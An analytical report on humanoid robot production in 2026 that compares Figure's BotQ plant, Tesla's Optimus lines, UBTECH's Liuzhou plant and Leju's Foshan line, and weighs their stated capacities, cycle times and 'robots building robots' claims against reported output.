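Most of what Figure has published about speeding up production concerns the robot's design. The previous model, Figure 02, was a prototype, and Figure made many of its parts by CNC machining, in which a computer-controlled machine cuts each part from a solid block. This suits prototypes because an engineer can change a part by changing the program, but it is slow. Figure timed every step in building Figure 02 and found that the number of parts and how they were made accounted for most of the assembly time.

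For Figure 03, the engineers merged parts where they could and switched to methods that shape a part in one step. Injection moulding forces molten plastic into a steel mould, die casting does the same with metal, and stamping presses sheet metal into shape. Figure says that parts that used to take over a week on a CNC machine now take under 20 seconds. A week contains about 30,000 periods of 20 seconds, so one mould could replace 30,000 machines for such a part. Figure presumably chose an extreme example, but a humanoid that took over a worker's station could hardly bring a gain on that scale, since it would have to work thousands of times faster than the worker.

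The drawback is that someone has to make the moulds first, usually by machining steel, and each one makes only one shape. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot has 200 moulded parts and each mould costs $50,000. The $10 million total adds $10,000 to the cost of each robot if Figure makes 1,000 of them, but only about $830 if it makes 12,000. Low output is therefore expensive for a plant like this, whereas Agility can build a few robots with screwdrivers without wasting much equipment.

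Frequent redesigns make the problem worse. Adcock says Figure has fully designed its next model, Figure 04 (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*). Any part that changes shape will need a new mould, so Figure may have to spread the cost of some Figure 03 moulds over a few thousand robots at most.

Even so, Adcock said on a tour of the campus in spring 2026 that Figure 03 cost roughly 90% less than Figure 01, down from hundreds of thousands of dollars to well under $100,000, according to Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*. Koetsier reports the same 90% as a saving on Figure 03's "predecessor", which would be Figure 02, so it's unclear which robot Adcock is comparing it with.

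### What Figure makes and what it buys

Figure assembles its robots' actuators, hands and batteries at BotQ, and does the final assembly there too. It also designed the motors, sensors and electronics itself. The company says it had little choice about much of this, because humanoid makers don't yet have the layers of suppliers that sell finished modules to car makers.

Outside companies make many of the individual parts. Figure lists more than three dozen kinds of component, some of which need specialised processes such as winding motors or making flexible screens and precise optics. By April 2026 it had vetted hundreds of suppliers. "In-house" therefore describes Figure's design and assembly better than its parts manufacturing. FANUC handles earlier stages of production too, casting and machining parts for its own motors.

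### Automation without humanoids

Figure has automated some of BotQ's work, but with machines that each do one job. One dispenses grease into the actuators' gearboxes, because it can control the amount and position better than a person with a grease gun. Another picks up, scans and tests every battery cell before loading it into a pack, which Figure says a robot does far faster than a human. Sourcery describes this robot as a custom-built machine that also balances the cells' voltages, so it is not a humanoid.

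This is fixed automation, and it works for the same reason FANUC's robot cells do. Battery cells are all the same size, and the machine can receive them in the same position each time. Humanoids would be more useful for jobs that vary too much for such a machine or change too often to justify building one. Carrying parts around a plant that engineers keep rearranging is a reasonable example.

### The update of April 2026

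In *Ramping Figure 03 Production*, an update from late April 2026, Figure reported that BotQ had delivered over 350 Figure 03s and had gone from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. The plant had more than 150 workstations, connected by Figure's own software for running production, and a separate line for each important module. Each robot passed through more than 50 inspection points during assembly. The finished robot then went through over 80 tests and long sessions of squats, shoulder presses and jogging, so that weak parts would fail before it left the plant.

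First-pass yield was 99.3% for batteries and "over 80%" for complete robots. The gap isn't surprising, because a robot has many more parts that can fail. Suppose a robot has thirty actuators, each with a 0.7% chance of failing the final tests, the same failure rate as the battery packs. Even if everything else were perfect, only about 81% of robots (0.993³⁰) would pass. At one robot an hour around the clock, a yield of 80% would leave almost five robots a day to diagnose and repair.

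Figure's component counts roughly match its reported number of robots. By then it had shipped over 500 battery packs, enough for 350 robots and some spares, and had made over 9,000 actuators, slightly short of the 10,500 needed for 350 robots with thirty actuators each. Thirty may have been a round number for planning, or Figure may count the small motors in the hands separately. All these numbers come from Figure itself, but they make it unlikely that BotQ had built many more robots than it reported.

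### What "one an hour" means

Figure says it has "demonstrated" a cycle time of one hour, but a plant can reach that rate for an afternoon and still produce few robots in a year. Figure also describes the change from one robot a day to one an hour as a 24-fold improvement, which is true only if the line runs 24 hours a day. At the same rate, a single eight-hour shift would produce eight robots a day.

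Running nonstop, a plant that finishes one robot an hour would make 8,760 a year, or 73% of the stated capacity of 12,000. To make 12,000, it would have to finish one every 44 minutes. But Figure says one an hour is the cycle time it needs to meet its production targets for Figure 03. Either those targets are below 12,000 a year, or Figure plans to run more than one line.

Actual output was much lower. According to DonanımHaber's *Figure AI, saat başı 1 insansı robot üretmeye başladı*, Figure said it would build 55 robots in the week of the update. Building one an hour nonstop would produce 168. At 55 a week, Figure would make about 2,900 robots a year, just under a quarter of the stated capacity.

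Output doesn't seem to have risen much after April. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* (2026) reported on 30 April that Figure had delivered just over 350 robots. About 190 days later, Adcock announced the 1,000th. That is about 650 robots in between, or 3.4 a day, which is one every seven hours. At one an hour, BotQ would have made more than 4,500 in that time.

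This average may be too low, since the plant could have reached 1,000 well before November. If it got there by the end of July, it made about seven robots a day from May to July, which is close to 55 a week but less than a third of one an hour. If the plant was that fast, Adcock had reason to give a higher total in November, unless output had slowed again.

Adcock also said that Figure built more robots in March 2026 than in its entire previous history, which is less impressive than it sounds. The plant had delivered only about 350 Figure 03s by the end of April, so unless production fell in April, it can't have made many more than 175 in March. A rate of 175 a month is less than one every four hours.

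A thousand humanoids is still a lot for an American company, since Agility probably built tens of robots in 2025. But the goal of 100,000 looks very distant. Figure set it in October 2025, so it has about three years left to make the other 99,000. That means averaging about 33,000 a year, nearly three times the first line's full stated capacity.

Figure hasn't explained the gap between its cycle time and its output. The line may have been short of parts or stopped for changes, or Figure may not need more robots yet. Adcock gave some support to the last explanation when he told Sourcery that the biggest obstacle to large-scale deployment was a lack of data. More copies of a robot that can't yet do enough useful work would be of little use, especially with a new model on the way.

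### Are humanoids working on the line?

In March 2025, Figure called "robots building robots" a key innovation. It described the plant again when it introduced Figure 03 in October 2025 and in its April 2026 update, but did not mention humanoids working on the line either time. Figure credited the higher output to better lines, software, inspection and suppliers.

On the spring tour, Adcock said that BotQ would eventually run with the lights out, with "robots only building robots". Sourcery describes workers and machines producing heads, batteries and limbs on the factory floor, but no humanoid doing assembly. Adcock was talking about full automation, so his remark doesn't rule out that a few robots were already helping.

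One website, Humanoid Intel, claims in *Figure AI's BotQ Is Now Building One Humanoid Per Hour* that Figure 03s already assemble components and handle materials at BotQ. The article gives no source, number of robots or example of a part they assemble, and these are the same two jobs Figure promised in 2025. The site most likely reported the plan as if it had already happened.

In November 2026 Adcock released a video of dozens of Figure 03s walking around Figure's headquarters, and techAU's *Figure show off dozens of humanoid robots walking the campus* noted that they weren't doing any real work. If Figure publishes videos like this, it would probably also publish one of a humanoid assembling an actuator if it had a good one, though it could still be running trials that it would rather not show.

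If Figure does announce such work, there is also reason to want more than a brief statement. In April 2025, Del Rey (2025) questioned in *Fortune* whether Adcock's comments and Figure's videos had exaggerated its work at BMW. Useful evidence would include the number of robots on the line, their tasks, their speed compared with a person's and how often someone has to step in.

A shortage of robots can't be holding Figure back. A Figure 03 runs for four to five hours on a charge, and its 2.25 kilowatt-hour battery should take a little over an hour to recharge at 2 kilowatts, so the robot could work about 80% of the time. About 190 robots could staff 150 workstations day and night if they could do everything a person does at the same speed, and Figure has built more than five times that many.

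The savings would be modest, too. If one person staffed each of the 150 workstations and the line finished a robot every hour, each robot would take 150 hours of human work, not far from the 100 hours implied by Agility's plan for RoboFab. At $40 an hour, that labor would cost $6,000. The true figure could be higher or lower, because machines may run some stations and others may need several people. But Figure says it has already cut the cost of a robot by far more than $6,000 through redesign, apparently without humanoid workers.

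### Where the robots went

Most of BotQ's early robots seem to have stayed with Figure. Sourcery reports that a few hundred robots were on the campus at any given time in spring 2026, when the plant had built only a few hundred in total. Figure says it uses them for research, data collection, and developing household and commercial uses, so a robot described as "delivered" has not necessarily been sold.

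Some of them greet visitors in the lobby or tidy a mock living room. Others spend day and night in a building called the Grid, where Figure recreates conditions at customers' sites to find faults before software or hardware changes reach customers. Figure wasn't yet selling its home robot. Outside the campus, Figure 03 has begun sorting parts and pulling carts at a BMW plant, as Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes.

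Figure hasn't published how many robots work outside its own research projects, according to *Новые человекоподобные роботы Figure 03 впервые самостоятельно покинули свой завод-изготовитель*, a November 2026 report by the Russian technology site iXBT. This makes demand hard to judge, because Figure can use investors' money to build robots for itself, whereas FANUC builds them to fill customers' orders. Adcock says Figure has over $2 billion in cash, so it can keep doing this for some time, but probably not at 12,000 robots a year, which would cost $600 million annually even at $50,000 each.

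### Figure's case for a bigger fleet

Figure argues that building robots for itself is worthwhile because a larger fleet produces more data. The data improves Helix, the company's AI control system, and a better Helix can do more jobs, which justifies building more robots. If those jobs eventually include assembly, the robots could help expand the fleet that trains them.

The argument is strongest for reliability. If a fault occurs once in every 10,000 hours of operation, one robot working 20 hours a day would show it about once in 500 days, while a fleet of 500 would show it about once a day. Figure says that running more robots for longer has exposed failures that it couldn't see at a smaller scale. Engineers can then fix them, or program the robot to keep working safely when they occur. A factory that relied on humanoids would need this reliability, because a robot that stops at one station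 can hold up the rest of the line.

The evidence that a bigger fleet makes the robots more skilled is weaker. In the April update, Figure presented the robots' new ability to climb stairs using cameras as something its larger fleet had made possible. But it trained the controller entirely in simulation and transferred it to the robots without further real-world training. A few robots would have been enough to check that it worked, though more could have made the testing faster.

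Figure's best published evidence for the value of data comes from a test of Helix 2.5 in September 2026. The robots had to collect toys, fold towels and make beds in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were new to the system. Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* reports that a version first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour, completed 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a version trained from scratch. The result supports Adcock's view that data is the bottleneck, although the data came from people.

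People also supply much more training data than the robots could. Koetsier reports that Index has 37.5 million videos and that Figure receives 81 minutes of training data every second, or about 117,000 hours a day. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would produce 20,000 hours. Figure could use the data from people to improve Helix a great deal without building another robot.

An hour of robot data may be much more useful than an hour of video for some tasks, probably including assembly. A video of someone pressing a bearing into place shows how their hands move but not how hard they push. Figure 03 has fingertip sensors that can detect three grams of force, so it could record how hard it pushes, and its failed attempts too. Robots practising at BotQ's workstations would collect this kind of data on the parts they are supposed to assemble. But Figure doesn't list production work at BotQ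 among the uses for its new robots.

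## Tesla's Optimus lines in Fremont and Austin

Tesla's plans are far larger than Figure's. Tesla is using part of its factory in Fremont, California, for its humanoid, Optimus, and wants the line there to make one million robots a year. It is also constructing a building in Austin, Texas, for a line that could one day make ten million a year. Tesla hasn't published its output, but according to one press account it was making several hundred robots a week in August 2026. That is several times Figure's 55 a week, but about a fiftieth of the rate Tesla wants from Fremont.

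### From cars to robots

The Fremont line replaces the one that made the Model S and Model X, according to Tesla's first-quarter shareholder letter, *Q1 2026 Update* (2026). *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the old line stopped producing cars in early May and that Tesla moved its workers and engineers to the robot programme. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that clearing out the old line took 46 days.

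Those 46 days cover only the removal of the old equipment. Tesla was still installing the new line in July and announced the start of production on 21 October, more than five months after the last cars. Chief executive Elon Musk said then that most of the equipment for a million robots a year was already in Fremont. About 10,000 components and production details still needed debugging, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии*, a report by iXBT.

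The old line made fewer than about 54,000 vehicles in 2025. That figure is Tesla's output of everything other than the Model 3 and Model Y, and it includes the Cybertruck, which Tesla builds in Texas. A million robots a year would be at least 18 times as many units from the same space.

Work on the Austin building began at the end of March 2026. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes drone footage showing that by September most of the main steel frame was up and builders were pouring concrete floors. The plant will make a later model, Optimus 4, and Tesla plans to make more of the parts itself there, including some circuit boards, according to a summary of its July earnings call in Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The German investor article *Tesla Aktie* expects the line to start up from 2027. Tesla describes ten million robots a year only as a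 long-term capacity and gives no date for reaching it.

Even the figure of one million is only what the design calls for. Tesla left the installed-capacity column blank for both Optimus sites in the factory table of its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Below the table, Tesla cautions that installed capacity is not the same as the current production rate.

### One robot every 30 seconds

Tesla's target for Fremont is 20,000 robots a week, or a million in 50 weeks. To meet it, the plant would have to finish a robot about every 30 seconds, day and night. The fastest rate Figure has demonstrated is one robot an hour. Tesla made about 35,000 vehicles a week worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, so Fremont would finish more than half as many robots as Tesla makes cars. At ten million robots a year, the Austin plant would finish one about every three seconds.

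If each Optimus took 100 hours to assemble, as Agility's plan implied for a Digit, building 20,000 a week at Fremont would take two million hours of work, or 50,000 full-time workers. The Austin plant would need about ten times as many. Tesla could hardly hire that many people, so it has to reduce the hours per robot. At ten hours each, Fremont would need 5,000 workers. The main ways to reduce the hours are simpler designs and fixed automation, and according to Lambert's source, Tesla's managers do want a continuous automated line.

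Humanoids could also fill the gap if they were able to do the work. An Optimus working 20 hours a day at human speed would put in 140 hours a week, so about 14,300 of them could supply the two million hours. Fremont at full rate would make that many in five days. A plant of this size would therefore have far more use for robot workers than RoboFab does.

### What Tesla said in October 2026

In its third-quarter letter, published on 21 October, Tesla called the robots coming off the new line "the first production-quality bots that we have manufactured". It also said the process had proved suitable for a commercial product. The letter doesn't give the number of robots built, as the French site Tesla Mag points out.

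On the earnings call that day, Musk said it would take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer" to reach 20,000 robots a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance*. He expected output to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, and warned that the growth would be bumpy. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) presents the end of 2027 as the target date, which is firmer than what Musk said.

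Musk expects Tesla to keep improving the robot's AI, mechanics, reliability and service life until about the end of 2027. Deliveries to outside companies should begin around then, at first for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock jobs. Musk said parts of the design are still changing, according to *ROUNDUP*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX.

Tesla's schedules for the design and the production line are hard to reconcile. If Tesla is still changing the design until late 2027 and the line reaches full speed at about the same time, Tesla will have had almost no practice building the final version. Every changed part may also need new moulds or new settings on the automated machines, as at BotQ. Tesla could finish the design before speeding up the line, or it could build many robots that it will soon replace. It seems to be choosing a mild form of the second option, since it has a use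 for unfinished robots.

The dates had not changed by the annual shareholder meeting on 3 December. Musk said Tesla was starting up the Fremont line and expected to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*. He said customers would probably be able to get one "in about a year", Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips* reports.

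### Several hundred a week

The only recent output figures come from a report of 25 September 2026 by The Information, a paywalled technology news site. According to Lambert's summary of it for the electric-car site Electrek, Tesla was building a few dozen robots a week during small-batch testing in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. Managers wanted the line to be able to build more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

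If "several hundred" a week means 400, Tesla was finishing a robot every 25 minutes on average. To reach 20,000 a week by October 2027, it would have to double its output about every eleven weeks, five or six times. Output grew faster than that when it went from dozens to hundreds, but a very small number is much easier to multiply. The Information found that the ramp had already run into trouble because the hands were fragile, parts didn't line up on the assembly line, and suppliers couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes.

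Tesla kept most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. Those working in its factories did specific, programmed tasks under supervision in tightly controlled areas, because the control software couldn't handle general tasks. A humanoid that repeats one programmed task in a fenced-off area is doing the job of a FANUC arm, probably more slowly and with more parts that can break. Tesla plans to sell a different version, which has to pass stricter durability tests.

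These numbers come from a single report, so we should treat them with some care. The August robots were probably trial builds that Tesla doesn't count as production, since it told shareholders in July that it expected to start production "soon" and said in October that production had started.

The October letter and call are the closest Tesla has come to a reply. Tesla's claim that the process suits a commercial product conflicts with the report of misaligned parts, although engineers could have fixed that problem by then. Musk largely agreed with The Information on the other points, saying that the hands were the hardest part and that reliability still needed a lot of work.

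"With Optimus, there is no supply chain," Musk said on the July call, according to a transcript published by AllMind AI. A company that makes electric cars can buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from firms that already make them, but nearly every part of Optimus is new. Tesla had to find companies willing to learn to make each part or make it in-house, and Musk called Optimus the hardest product to scale up that Tesla had ever made. In September Tesla approved three suppliers, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, for mass production of Optimus components. Magnets from China are also a constraint.

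### Why the hands break

Hands have held Optimus back since at least 2025. Sherwood News' *Tesla’s mission-critical Optimus project is reportedly falling behind* cites a report that year by The Information that many finished bodies were sitting without hands or forearms. A human-like hand needs many small joints in very little space, so its parts are thin and carry large loads for their size.

Another reason Musk gave at the December meeting was that robot hands can't repair themselves as human hands do, according to a Citi analyst's notes reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *SpaceX Merger Not Guaranteed* (2026). Minor wear in a person's skin and tendons heals overnight, but in a robot it adds up. A robot that grips something every ten seconds for 20 hours a day closes its hand 7,200 times a day, or about 2.6 million times a year. A hand that seems sturdy in a demonstration may have closed only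 a few thousand times.

For a factory staffed by robots, the cost of spare hands may matter less than the work of fitting them. If each hand on the 14,300 robots needed to staff Fremont wore out in six weeks, the plant would use up roughly 250,000 hands a year, about an eighth of the two million it would make for new robots. Tesla could probably afford that. But somebody would have to replace nearly 700 hands a day and recalibrate the robots afterwards, and each broken hand might stop a station on a line that finishes a robot every 30 seconds. FANUC still leaves this sort of repair work to people.

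Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees with Musk that hands are hard, but adds that a robot must also perceive its surroundings and correct for whatever it is unsure of. Digi24's *Secretele din spatele proiectului Optimus*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, quotes him as saying that the problem is teaching these robots to do something useful. The article also reports that Tesla engineers had remotely controlled the robots in most public demonstrations up to then, and that some of Musk's employees doubted Optimus would be much use for industrial work.

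A public failure in December 2025 added to those doubts. An Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Some viewers thought a remote operator had been taking off a headset, which would explain the gesture, but the video doesn't show who or what was controlling the robot.

### The Optimus Academy

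Tesla hopes to solve the software problem with practice. In what it calls the Optimus Academy, 10,000 to 20,000 robots would try a wide range of tasks, and Tesla would use the results to train the next version of the AI model. *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tesla needs so many robots because it lacks training data. The first robots from Fremont are going to the academy.

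The idea of learning from a fleet comes from Tesla's cars, millions of which send back driving data. Musk said that the big difference with Optimus was that "we don't have this vast fleet" to learn from. But a car with a person at the wheel records somebody doing the job properly, while a robot that can't yet do a job mostly records its own failures. The robot therefore needs a person to guide it or a reliable way of telling which attempts worked. Checking the result is easy for some tasks, since a camera can show whether a screw is in its hole, but it is much harder to check whether a cable will work loose after a month.

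If the Academy's robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would still record 200,000 to 400,000 hours of data a day, compared with the roughly 117,000 that Figure receives from people. Tesla can also afford the Academy more easily than Figure could. At an assumed $50,000 each, 20,000 robots would cost $1 billion, or 5% of the roughly $20 billion that Tesla expected to invest in 2026.

Filling the Academy would absorb everything Tesla makes for 25 to 50 weeks at 400 robots a week, or 10 to 20 weeks at 1,000 a week. Low sales before the end of 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of problems on the line. High output would also be weak evidence of outside demand, because Tesla would be its own biggest customer, as Figure seems to be.

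The value of the robots' practice depends largely on how well it carries over from one design to the next. If Tesla changes the hands in 2027, practice at recognising objects and planning tasks should still be useful, but the robots may have to relearn how hard to grip. Fragile hands would also slow practice, and the tasks that wear them out fastest are probably the ones that matter most for assembly.

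### How earlier targets turned out

Tesla built a few dozen Optimus robots in 2024, and in March 2025 Musk told employees that he wanted to build at least 5,000 that year, according to heise online's *Optimus Bot*. Electrek's *Tesla Optimus is in shambles as head of program exits, production delayed* gives his goal as 5,000 to 10,000.

By the end of May 2025, Tesla had parts for 1,200 robots and had completed close to 1,000, DIGITIMES reported. It then paused to revise the design because joint motors were overheating, transmissions wore out early and the battery didn't last long enough. Tesla later cut the target to 2,000, according to reports cited by TrendForce, and eventually dropped the goal of 5,000. The Information reported that Tesla had built only "hundreds", according to Quartz. The two counts may not conflict, since sources can differ on whether a robot without hands is complete.

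In October 2025 Musk announced new dates for Optimus. Tesla would unveil the third version in February or March 2026 and have a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The line is the promise Tesla has come closest to keeping, with most of the equipment in place by October 2026. But even if Tesla reached 1,000 robots a week at the end of the year, the line would be running at about 5% of its designed rate.

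Tesla evidently finds it easier to install machinery than to produce finished robots with it. Money and experience with car factories help with installation, but production depends on new parts from new suppliers and on a design that keeps changing. Musk's current estimate of "at least a year" to reach 20,000 robots a week is vaguer than his targets for 2025, which is to his credit, but the record is a good reason to treat a year as the minimum.

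### Optimus building Optimus

Musk has reportedly compared Optimus with a von Neumann machine, one that can copy itself. The robots Tesla was building in 2026 don't fit that description. Tesla's shareholder letters for the first two quarters describe the Fremont line but don't mention any Optimus working on it. According to the letters, the first robots go to the Academy. According to Lambert's summary of The Information's report, some are in Tesla's factories, but the summary doesn't mention any helping to make robots.

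At the December meeting, Musk guessed that Optimus might one day bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, and said that making it was at least ten times harder than designing it. The meeting would have been a natural occasion to announce any work on robots making robots, but neither MarketBeat's account nor Sözcü's *Otomotiv devi fabrikalarında seri üretime geçiyor* mentions it. Either could have left out a passing remark.

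Tesla has one advantage over Figure in getting robots to reproduce with little outside help, because it makes more of the materials itself. It has begun refining lithium and making cathode material in Texas, where it can also make more than 40 gigawatt-hours of battery cells a year. A million robots with batteries the size of Figure 03's would need about 2.3 gigawatt-hours, or less than 6% of that. Tesla and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, are also planning a chip plant called Terafab. These plants bring Tesla closer to making all of its robots' materials, but people and fixed automation can run them without Optimus.

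Tesla plans to sell Optimus from about the end of 2027 for repetitive jobs that go on day and night. Its Fremont line should have many such jobs by then. Tesla knows those jobs better than it knows any customer's, has engineers on site and wouldn't have to persuade anybody to buy. If it starts selling robots to other manufacturers while people still do the repetitive work on the Optimus line, the most likely explanation will be that Optimus can't yet do that work well enough.

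## UBTECH's Liuzhou plant and Leju's Foshan line

UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen in southern China, says that its humanoids already work in its own humanoid plant. None of the American companies has shown that its humanoids do the same. UBTECH's plant, in the city of Liuzhou, started production on 12 September 2026, and the company calls the operation "robots building robots". But it also says that the humanoids only unload, stack and carry materials, while people and other machines put the robots together.

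### A plant with a digital copy

The Liuzhou plant covers 14,000 square metres, about twice the area of RoboFab, and has the same stated capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year. It mainly makes two families of industrial robot, the two-legged Walker S and the wheeled Cruzr. UBTECH says a robot can leave the line every 10 minutes.

UBTECH developed the plant with the industrial software division of the German company Siemens. When the two companies signed their agreement in March 2026, they wanted UBTECH to reach a capacity of 10,000 robots within the year, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH, Siemens forge strategic partnership to scale robot production* (2026). Gasgoo's trade report *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) describes how engineers used Siemens software to make a full-scale digital copy of the workshop, including its workstations, shelves and driverless vehicles.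 They can simulate the flow of parts from the arrival of materials to the shipping of finished robots, and correct the layout before moving any machines.

The need to plan and install new lines probably held FANUC back, at least partly. A simulation should make the planning cheaper, but people still have to design the layout and install the equipment.

The two companies also wrote the software that runs the plant. It schedules the work, sends materials to the stations and records each robot's parts, assembly settings and test results. If a batch of gearboxes is faulty, UBTECH should be able to find every robot that contains a gearbox from that batch.

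Each finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests, then through a brightly lit tunnel where inspectors or cameras look for surface flaws. At one robot every 10 minutes, at least 24 robots would have to be under test at any time. An automated store holds 112 robots in 65 square metres. At the same rate, a single daily shift would fill the store in a little over two days, so UBTECH would have to ship robots soon after making them or keep them somewhere else.

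### What the humanoids do in Liuzhou

The fullest account of UBTECH's statement is *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台*, by the journalists 张 and 刘 (2026). Two wheeled models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, help with tasks that are all material handling: taking boxes off pallets, stacking them, and loading and carrying materials. Their 3D cameras and AI control let them cope with a box that has shifted or a stack arranged differently from the last one. Gasgoo adds that they work alongside human staff.

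UBTECH lists different equipment for final assembly, none of it humanoid. The company uses collaborative arms, driverless vehicles, worktables that rotate 360 degrees, and power-assist manipulators, which normally bear the weight of a heavy part while a worker guides it into place.

Some outlets give the robots a bigger role. Khaama Press, citing unnamed company officials, reports that robots with 3D cameras, force sensors and touch sensors pick up small components and install them precisely. That description would fit a collaborative arm as well as a humanoid. UBTECH's statement, which Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* reports in English, keeps the humanoids' jobs separate from final assembly. A company promoting "robots building robots" would be unlikely to leave out humanoids that installed parts, so Khaama Press most likely confused humanoids with collaborative arms.

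Siemens' role doesn't support the bigger claim either, since it supplied planning and management software rather than robots. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* states that humanoids in Liuzhou do not assemble other humanoids from start to finish, and that special-purpose machines, robot arms and people still do most of the precise assembly.

Collaborative arms tighten screws in Walkers at Liuzhou, so robots do help build robots there. But the plant mainly makes humanoids, not arms, which limits how far it can copy itself. To open a second plant like this one, UBTECH would need another set of arms, worktables and test equipment, and the humanoids from the first plant could replace only the Cruzrs.

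UBTECH would choose other machines over humanoids for assembly partly because a humanoid would probably drive screws more slowly and at greater expense. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws of over 50 types, so a line that finished a robot every 10 minutes would have to drive about 200 a minute. At five seconds a screw, that would keep 17 screwdrivers constantly busy, although suppliers may deliver some modules with the screws already in. UBTECH has installed a system that feeds the right screw, sets the tightening force and records the result. Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* says that collaborative arms help the workers drive the screws.

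UBTECH hasn't said how many Cruzrs work in the plant, but it may not need many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parts for one robot arrive in 20 boxes and each box must be moved three times, at a minute per move. That is an hour of carrying per robot. At an output of six robots an hour, six Cruzrs working at human speed could do all the carrying.

It is also unclear how independently the robots work. In the first half of 2026 UBTECH used both remote control and AI models to have its robots perform industrial tasks, according to an iXBT report, *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026). The report doesn't cover Liuzhou, which opened later, but a Cruzr that needs a remote operator for part of the day saves less labour than it appears to.

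### One robot every ten minutes

At one robot every 10 minutes, the Liuzhou plant would need about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, to make the 10,000 robots that are its stated annual capacity. Working one shift a day, five days a week, it would have about 250 shifts a year, so it could stand idle for a sixth of its working time and still reach that capacity. If it ran nonstop at the same speed, it would make more than 52,000 robots a year.

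This makes Liuzhou's stated capacity more conservative than Figure's, since BotQ couldn't make 12,000 robots a year even if it finished one every hour, day and night. But 张 and 刘 make clear that 10 minutes is the design cycle time, and UBTECH has not published the plant's output. Figure demonstrated its target cycle time but then averaged about one robot every seven hours.

UBTECH claimed in a social media post, reproduced in NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026), that it had gone from 1,000 robots to 10,000 in under nine months. The company says it delivered more than 1,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. If the post's 1,000 refers to those robots, UBTECH is comparing deliveries with a new plant's capacity.

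The number of people working in the plant would be more informative than the cycle time, but UBTECH hasn't published that either. If a Walker took 100 hours to assemble, as Agility's plan implied for a Digit, finishing six an hour would take 600 people on every shift. A much smaller workforce would be good evidence that the arms and other machines are replacing labour, unless UBTECH was also buying more of its modules ready-made.

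### Leju's line in Foshan

In spring 2026, Leju Robotics and the equipment manufacturer Dongfang Precision launched a humanoid production line in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong. Fox News reports that the line has 24 assembly stages and 77 inspection steps, and that Leju handles design and software while Dongfang handles production. Apptronik and Jabil divide their work in roughly the same way.

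The Foshan line's stated capacity is also more than 10,000 robots a year, but at a slower rate of one every 30 minutes. At that rate, making 10,000 would take 5,000 hours, or 625 eight-hour shifts. Foshan would have to run around the clock to match what Liuzhou could make in one eight-hour shift a day.

People's Daily Online's *Automated humanoids production line in place* reports that 92% of "key processes" on the line are automated, but doesn't explain which processes are key or how they were counted. The figure could refer to 22 of the 24 assembly stages or 71 of the 77 inspections, since both round to 92%.

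The figure is a share of processes, not of work. Suppose building a robot involves 25 key processes. Before automation, 23 of them took a worker 10 minutes each, and the other two, wiring and calibration, took five hours each. Automating the 23 short ones would give a figure of 92%, but people would still do 10 of the nearly 14 hours of work, or about 72%.

The companies also say that output is more than 50% higher than with older methods, according to Fox News. This suggests that the labour saving was modest. If they mean output per worker, each robot now takes about a third less labour than before. Automating 92% of the labour would have raised output per worker twelvefold. This is only weak evidence, because they may mean output per hour or per square metre, and the older methods may already have been partly automated.

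*Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes the work there in more detail, based on an August 2026 visit. Workers fetch parts from cabinets that unlock after the system checks their identity. The system weighs the remaining parts and detects the removal of even a single washer. Driverless vehicles take the sorted parts to workstations, where technicians work closely with automated equipment to build the arms, legs, torsos and heads in parallel. The steps include wiring and sensor calibration. At the end of the line, technicians push each robot firmly to test its balance.

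The account doesn't mention a humanoid doing any of these jobs. In Foshan, people fetch the parts, which is much like the work UBTECH has given its Cruzr robots.

Wiring and calibration are likely candidates for the remaining 8%. Cables bend, so a machine may not find them in the same position twice. Calibration is hard because the industry has no common standards for components, Li Deping of Jinan University explains in the same article. Each robot model therefore needs its own settings for movement and force, and it is very difficult to make thousands of robots that behave alike.

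### 16,123 humanoids, 921 of them full-size

UBTECH's total sales may overstate demand for the Liuzhou plant's robots. The company sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Only 921 of them were full-size and the other 15,202 were smaller models, according to the half-year report figures in HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026).

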